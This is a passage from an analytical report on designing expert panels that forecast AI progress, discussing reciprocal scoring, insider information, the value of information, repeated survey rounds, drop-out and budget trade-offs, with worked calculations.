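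In the experiment with online workers, people scored against the superforecasters' answers were almost exactly as accurate as people scored against actual outcomes, and significantly more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which also covered each person's low and high estimates, the first group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03). That measure penalises each of a person's five estimates for its distance from the result, so it favours narrow ranges and is a poor test of whether people reported their uncertainty honestly.

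Karger and colleagues then used the method for questions whose answers can't be checked. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. The teams couldn't talk to each other, but they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Some later research supports their ranking, such as the finding that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. But other studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy.

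The forecasters agreed with each other, but their forecasts were too low. Assuming no new policy, their median forecast was 280,000 US deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The true figures were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in 2021 by late September. Scoring people against each other can't correct an error that both teams make, and forecasts of AI progress have often been too low in every group at once.

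Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to leave out what only they know. This weakness is particularly serious for AI, where the funder is paying practitioners for their early knowledge. Suppose a laboratory researcher has seen unpublished results and puts the chance of some milestone at 80%, but expects the other group to say 40%. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters report a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. The researcher would report 60% if they cared equally about the truth and the prize, and 48% if they cared four times as much about the prize (author's calculations).

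Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each person on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time, so a forecaster can safely use it. This works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for a training result that only a few employees of one company know about and aren't allowed to discuss.

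Forecasters can also cheat in ordinary ways, such as by agreeing on an answer with a friend on the other team. An organiser can make this harder by hiding who is on which team. Seven of the 19 COVID-19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. They estimated the average difference at about 15%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends scores of this kind as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for subjects such as long-range scenarios. LEAP used none in its first three rounds but plans to try them, and the Forecasting Research Institute is testing which version best encourages accuracy while remaining easy to understand. Until it has results, paying a flat fee for long-range questions and accuracy prizes for near-term ones seems safer.

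### The question about future panellists

LEAP tried another way of making a vague question scoreable, and it went wrong. In its first round, it asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Nobody could score a direct answer about the pace of progress, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which of these happened, but the institute can check the share by asking the panel.

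The institute first reported the answers as the chance that progress would *be* rapid. titotal also found a third version in a footnote, which described the answers as the chance that panellists would choose "rapid".

Suppose a member thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 20% to call it rapid if it isn't. The expected share of the panel calling it rapid is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, which is the best answer under the squared-error scoring that LEAP uses. If LEAP scored by the plain distance between the answer and the result, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. The panel's average answer was 23%, and under the same assumptions, a member who gave that answer would think rapid progress had only a 4% chance (author's calculations, adapting titotal's example).

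Hardly anyone would work this out during a survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what members had to estimate. At least one superforecaster has admitted misreading it. The institute's own staff had also confused the versions, so many other respondents probably misread the question too.

The corrected report says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a LEAP organiser and an inventor of reciprocal scoring, defended asking about the panel, arguing that it separates a stubborn member's views from those of their peers in a way that researchers can reward. Karger also said that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't undermine the rest of the report. A commenter on titotal's post said that asking people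 about others is a common way to get honest answers on sensitive subjects.

These are fair points, but two members who give the same answer may have opposite beliefs about AI and different opinions of their colleagues. titotal suggests asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding a question about the panel that the organisers can score. Members would earn no accuracy pay for the direct answer, which is the one readers want, but this seems a small loss because a prize paid in 2030 would have motivated little thought in 2025.

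### People with inside information

Accuracy pay rewards people most when they already know the answer. If *s* is $5,675, the amount that would repay an hour of a practitioner's research, someone whose secret knowledge moves them from 30% to certainty gains about $2,800 on one question (author's calculation). The forecaster's employer won't want them to make that forecast, though a funder may welcome it.

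Employers have become stricter about staff betting on inside information as prediction markets have grown. In early 2026, OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information to bet on sites such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reposts *Wired*'s report, quotes a spokesperson as saying that staff may not use such information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". According to Semafor, the company had recently updated its policy to make the ban clear. Gaskin (2026) describes the ban as covering only cases where inside knowledge would give an unfair advantage. The US Senate and several state governments have banned their staff from these markets altogether.

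Other companies are less clear. Google had no comment when Semafor asked. Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* reports allegations that a Google employee was among those who profited from inside information. Apple restricted its employees' use of prediction markets in November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

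An employer's rule against using confidential information for personal gain could easily cover an accuracy prize, even though a survey panel isn't a betting site, and a cautious employee might think it covers the flat fee as well. Several LEAP members already skip questions because of what they know, so LEAP didn't treat fast completion alone as a sign of low effort.

Skipping a question protects the member, but it removes the best-informed answers from the questions where practitioners should have the greatest advantage. If the people who skip tend to know that progress is faster than outsiders think, the panel's median will be too low. Asking them to forecast from public information alone is not much better, because people can't forget the unpublished results they have seen. Skipping can also reveal information. If LEAP published that every member from one laboratory had declined to forecast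 a benchmark, traders would draw conclusions about that laboratory's unpublished work.

An organiser could let laboratory staff opt out of accuracy prizes and take only the flat fee, or send the fee to charity. They would not earn more by using confidential information, and would have less to explain to their employer. It would also help to ask them about things that confidentiality rules are less likely to cover, such as which public benchmarks are no longer informative and which questions the panel should ask.

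## How to divide expert time between questions and rounds

A LEAP practitioner spends about 44 minutes on a round, enough for five or six questions. A funder can use that time to ask about many subjects once or about a few subjects repeatedly. The better choice depends mostly on which answers could change the funder's plans.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two programmes. Programme A is worth $3 million if AI reaches some milestone by 2028 and nothing otherwise. Programme B is worth $1.5 million either way. The foundation thinks the milestone has a 40% chance, so A is worth $1.2 million on average, and the foundation would choose B.

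Now suppose the foundation can ask a panel first, and expects the panel to move its estimate to either 60% or 20%, with equal chances. (The two have to average 40%, because if the foundation expected the panel to raise its estimate on average, it should already have raised it.) At 20%, the foundation still chooses B and gains nothing. At 60%, A is worth $1.8 million, so the foundation switches and gains $300,000. Since this happens half the time, the forecast is worth $150,000. Economists call this expected gain from deciding with the forecast rather than without it the value of information.

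If the panel could only move the estimate to 35% or 45%, A would never be worth more than $1.35 million. The foundation would choose B whatever the panel said, so the forecast would be worth nothing.

LEAP's practitioners cost about $9,200 per question, so a panel of that size would pay for itself if one question in 16 were worth $150,000. With ten practitioners, at $333 per question, one in 450 would be enough (author's calculations). These figures assume that the foundation acts on the forecast and that the forecast is right on average. If the panel says 60% when the true chance is 50%, switching to A gains nothing on average. Forecasts of AI progress have more often been too low than too high. A foundation that is told 40% when the true chance is 60% will stay with B and lose $300,000 on average.

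### Finding questions that change minds

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding informative questions by interviewing 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. Most did this for three successive dates, each time assuming that the earlier event had happened. The answers form a tree whose branches lead to different estimates of extinction risk. Interviewees learned the method in about ten minutes and could win $1,000 if one of their questions ranked among the most valuable.

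The research team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Rating them all carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first gave each a snap judgment of about a minute. The questions that survived got about 20 minutes each. Raters estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The team then calculated how much uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is its entropy,

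*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. An alarming event scores badly if it almost never happens, and so does a likely event that would leave everyone's estimate where it was.

Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The best question about 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. Its answer would remove 3.55% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

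The lead is less solid than it looks. One superforecaster's answers gave the question about 2030 a score of about 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5% (author's calculation). The comparison was also easy to win, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, because forecasting sites don't try to write questions that are informative about something else. The scores are based on what people say would change their minds, which may differ from what actually changes them.

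The researchers call their score "value of information" too, but it measures changes in belief. The foundation in the example cares about changes in what it funds. The table applies both measures to the choice between A and B (author's calculations).

| Estimate before the forecast | Estimate after it (equal chances) | Uncertainty removed | Value to the foundation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 20% or 60% | 12.8% | $150,000 |
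| 40% | 35% or 45% | 0.8% | $0 |
| 48% | 43% or 53% | 0.7% | $45,000 |
| 10% | 1% or 19% | 16.6% | $0 |

The forecast that removes the most uncertainty is useless here, because A becomes the better programme only above 50%. So a funder should work out the probability at which it would switch programmes before it asks anyone to rate questions, and its own staff should probably do some of the rating. Raters differ a lot. The specialists' top question was whether the world would still lack a safe, human-level AI system in 2070. The superforecasters, who thought extinction very unlikely, ranked it seventh of 13.

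The specialists in the study were happy to suggest questions, and many said the interview made them think in new ways, but they were much less keen to rate the results. The team eventually let them choose between rating three questions and six. It had also asked five colleagues who knew the specialists' views to pick questions on their behalf. For 2030, the specialists tended to give lower scores to the questions these colleagues had ranked higher.

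Twenty-one hours of interviews would cost about $4,800 at LEAP's hourly rate for practitioners, or a tenth of the practitioners' fees for Wave 2 (author's calculation). Writing the 75 questions took far more work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest keeping only one or two questions per interview and having AI models do some of the writing and filtering.

LEAP has since asked more questions that connect AI progress to outcomes funders care about. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, in which the median practitioner expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, in which the median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was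 1.65 million with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Forecasts of global life satisfaction barely differed. If the panel is right, a health foundation has much more reason to pay for forecasts of the pace of AI than a foundation that cares mainly about life satisfaction.

### Asking the same people again

Once a funder has a question worth asking, it may want to know whether the answer is changing. It can put the question to the same people again or to a fresh sample. Suppose each round has *n* people whose answers have variance σ². With fresh samples, the variance of the measured change in the average is

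2σ²/*n*.

If the same people answer twice, and their two answers have a correlation of *r*, it is

2σ²(1 − *r*)/*n*.

The second figure is smaller because some differences between people are stable. If one member is 20 points more optimistic than the rest in both rounds, that difference disappears when the organiser subtracts one average from the other. With *r* at 0.8, a panel needs a fifth as many people to detect the same change.

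Practitioners' answers to the question about Millennium Prize Problems had a standard deviation of about 38 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point shift in the average, an organiser would need about 227 new people in each round, at a cost of $37,800, or a standing panel of about 45, at $7,500 (author's calculations). The saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the same person's answers in different rounds. If *r* were only 0.5, the panel would need half as many people as each new sample.

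LEAP has repeated one question so far, which asks how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Members rate the impact on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Between Wave 1 and Wave 8, about nine months apart, the practitioners' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 practitioners and superforecasters answered both times. Of these, 74% changed their forecast by at most one point, 15% raised it by more and 11% lowered it by more.

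Those percentages suggest that the typical member's answer moved by a little under one point. With at least 204 practitioners answering twice, the standard error of their average change is about 0.06, so the rise of 0.20 is very unlikely to be noise. If the correlation between a member's two answers is 0.8, two fresh samples of the same size would have had a standard error of about 0.14, too large to be sure that opinion had moved (author's rough calculations). Fresh samples would also not have shown that some members became less impressed by AI.

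Asking the same people again adds little to an estimate of what the field believes at any one time, because a member's second answer mostly repeats the first. Two rounds with the same 50 people give about as precise an average as one round with 56 (author's calculation, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between a member's two answers). A funder who wants only that estimate should spend the money on new people.

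### Drop-out, fatigue and familiarity

Panels lose members over time. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of practitioners who finished LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third. If LEAP had kept losing 4% each round, about 60% of the original practitioners would have remained by the eighth. LEAP seems to have done slightly better. About 400 practitioners and superforecasters finished at least one of the first three surveys, so the 264 who answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8 are about two-thirds of the early members (author's calculations).

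Losing members makes the panel less precise, but it does more harm if the people who leave forecast differently from those who stay. Suppose 30% of a panel leaves, and their forecasts averaged ten points lower than everyone else's. The panel's average rises by three points although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only the members who answered both times, as the institute did, removes this false trend, but it doesn't show how the people who left would have changed their forecasts.

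Long surveys probably make members drop out faster. Pew aims to keep its American Trends Panel surveys of public opinion to 10 to 15 minutes, far less than LEAP takes. Members who stay may also get tired and start copying last year's answers, which would raise *r* by making the panel look more consistent than it is.

Answering questions can also change what people think. In the conditional trees study, seven superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction in July 2023 and again in early 2024. Five did not change their estimates, but one went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, which raised the group's average from about 0.25% to 0.94%. McCaslin and colleagues say that either events in between or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may explain the changes. A reader who didn't know about the exercise would have taken the higher average as a change in expert opinion.

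An organiser can look for this effect by adding newcomers to each repeated round and comparing them with the older members. But with 30 newcomers, 50 older members and the 38-point spread, the organiser could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 points or more (author's calculation). An organiser with a small panel therefore can't tell whether the repeated rounds are changing the opinions they are meant to measure. This matters less to a funder who wants accurate predictions, since members who have practised and thought hard about a question ought to forecast it better.

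### How often to ask

Murphy and colleagues planned to repeat some LEAP questions once a year to track opinion, and to add one-off questions when a new model, benchmark or policy debate comes along. They expected to run 12 surveys in a typical year. By 7 July 2026, LEAP had finished ten in about 13 months, or about nine a year. The pace has since increased, with Waves 8, 9 and 10 opening about four weeks apart.

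A year between rounds seems about right for broad questions, given how little most members changed their forecasts in nine months, but it is far too long for benchmarks. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median practitioner expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on that post, the score meant solving five problems out of 15, so luck may have helped. Even so, a yearly panel would have left the funder with the out-of-date forecast for another eleven months.

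The same thing happened during Wave 8. Members forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the median practitioner expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Members who answered on 10 May could start from a figure about twice as high as the one available in April, so the two groups were in effect answering different questions.

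A funder can also decide how often to repeat a question based on how close the last forecast was to the switching point. Suppose a forecast typically drifts by five points a quarter, in either direction. For the foundation choosing between A and B, a forecast of 40% has about a 2% chance of being above the 50% switching point after three months and a 16% chance after a year. A forecast of 20% has about a 0.1% chance after a year (author's calculations). The foundation could reasonably repeat the question every six months if the last forecast was 40%, and wait until something unexpected happens if it was 20%.

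### Three ways to spend $100,000

At LEAP's fees, $100,000 a year would pay for any of these:

- a monthly panel of 50 practitioners, surveyed 12 times
- a quarterly panel of 150 practitioners, surveyed four times
- a mixed panel of 25 practitioners and 50 superforecasters, surveyed 12 times

The table compares them, assuming five questions per survey. The typical miss comes from the group-size formula, assuming no bias and a correlation of 0.5 between errors in the same group. The range for the mixed panel covers correlations of 0.2 to 0.45 between the two groups. The last two columns use the 38-point spread, a correlation of 0.8 between a member's answers in different rounds, and LEAP's early drop-out rates (author's calculations).

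| Panel | Questions a year | Typical miss | Smallest shift in practitioners' average that it could reliably detect | Practitioners left in the last round, without replacements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly | 60 | 14.3 points | 9.5 points | 26 |
| Quarterly | 20 | 14.2 points | 5.5 points | 106 |
| Mixed | 60 | 12.0–13.9 points | 13.5 points | 13 |

The quarterly panel is the best design for tracking what practitioners think. It detects the smallest changes, loses the smallest share of its members and takes only about three hours of each member's time a year. It also needs only 20 questions, so writing and resolving them costs less.

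For predictions, the mixed panel is at least as good as the monthly one and uses half as many practitioner hours. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than practitioners have, so including them can make forecasts of benchmark scores worse. But the funder can ignore them on those questions and rely on the 25 practitioners. If practitioners' forecasts are ten points too low, the 25 would typically miss by 17.5 points, compared with 17.4 for the monthly panel's 50 (author's calculation). On other questions, the monthly panel would lack the superforecasters' help.

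Few funders have 60 questions a year whose answers could change a grant decision. If a funder surveyed the mixed panel four times a year instead of 12, the panel would cost $33,300 and be just as accurate on each question. The funder could spend some of the remaining $66,700 on interviews to find better questions and the rest on grants.

### Keeping practitioners on call

A fourth design uses AI forecasters for the routine work and surveys practitioners only when the AI forecasts differ widely from each other or from the practitioners' last answer, or when they cross the funder's switching point. For $24,960, a funder could have three AI forecasters update 20 questions every week for a year, at $8 a forecast. The other $75,000 would pay for 15 extra surveys of 30 practitioners each (author's calculations).

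This would have helped in May, when METR's result made the panel's forecasts out of date within days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, and recommends deciding in advance what would prompt a reassessment. One of its examples is AI completing multi-week software projects without human help.

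The biggest weakness of waiting for forecasters of AI progress to disagree before surveying them is that they tend to make the same mistakes. They may agree just when they are all wrong, and the funder could miss the next surprise. Adding triggers that don't depend on forecasts, such as a benchmark score well above its recent trend, would be safer. The funder could also hold three of the 15 surveys on random dates to find out what the triggers miss.

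False alarms could also use up the budget. Checking 20 questions weekly means 1,040 checks a year. If 2% of them are false alarms, they would trigger about 21 surveys, but the funder has money for only 15 (author's calculation).

Practitioners may not be available at short notice. LEAP keeps its surveys open for three or four weeks, and a five-day survey would probably get fewer answers from the busiest people. A small retainer might help. Nobody seems to have tried this design, so a funder would do well to run it alongside an ordinary panel for the first year.

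### Using early scores

When questions start to resolve, the organiser can give more weight to members who did well, or replace those who did badly. Early scores are easy to over-interpret. In the ACE tournament, people's accuracy on one set of about 21 questions had a correlation of 0.74 with their accuracy on another. With an average score from *k* unrelated questions, that implies the organiser should expect about

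*k*/(*k* + 7.4)

of a member's lead over the group to last. After ten questions, this is 57%. But 20 AI benchmark questions that resolve on the same day may contain no more information than two unrelated ones, and then it is only a fifth. A member who beat the panel's average Brier score by 0.10 would be likely to beat it by about 0.02 next time (author's calculations, which assume that AI questions behave like questions on world politics).

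Reweighting forecasters is better than replacing them at this stage, because it costs nothing and the organiser can undo it. Replacing someone also means the organiser can't compare their later answers with their earlier ones. The organiser can keep the whole panel, publish an unweighted median to show what members believe, and calculate a separate forecast that gives accurate members more weight. But there is little reason to keep paying people who make no effort.

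It is much less certain that the same scores predict accuracy about 2040. Murphy and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2022 tournament that found no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term beliefs. The accurate forecasters didn't share a distinctive view of the distant future, so giving them more weight would have changed the long-range forecasts very little. They may still be better at long-range forecasting.

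LEAP found something similar among members of the public. The organisers had earlier forecasting scores for 832 of them, based on 24 short-term questions on subjects such as the weather and share prices. They compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The two groups gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 50% of these forecasts, and the more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%.

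Forecasters' scores on AI questions might distinguish them better, because short-range and long-range views of AI are connected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for the end of 2025, but were no more accurate than the others that year. In a year like 2026, when benchmark scores rose much faster than most people expected, they would probably be more accurate. An organiser who reweighted the panel by accuracy every year could therefore alternate between favouring optimists and favouring sceptics.

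The Forecasting Research Institute plans to find the members who were most accurate on benchmark questions and look at what they believe about other subjects. It expects much better evidence as questions resolve in 2027 and 2030, and funders will be able to use it for free.

Organisers can also check, before long-range forecasts resolve, whether forecasters revise them as much as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this with their raters' estimates of extinction after the 2030 questions resolve. A funder could do the same over one year by asking members for the chance of some outcome by 2040, and how that chance would change if a particular milestone arrived by next December, then repeating the first question the following January. A member who said the milestone would double their estimate, but left it unchanged when the milestone arrived, probably didn't give a considered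 answer the first time.
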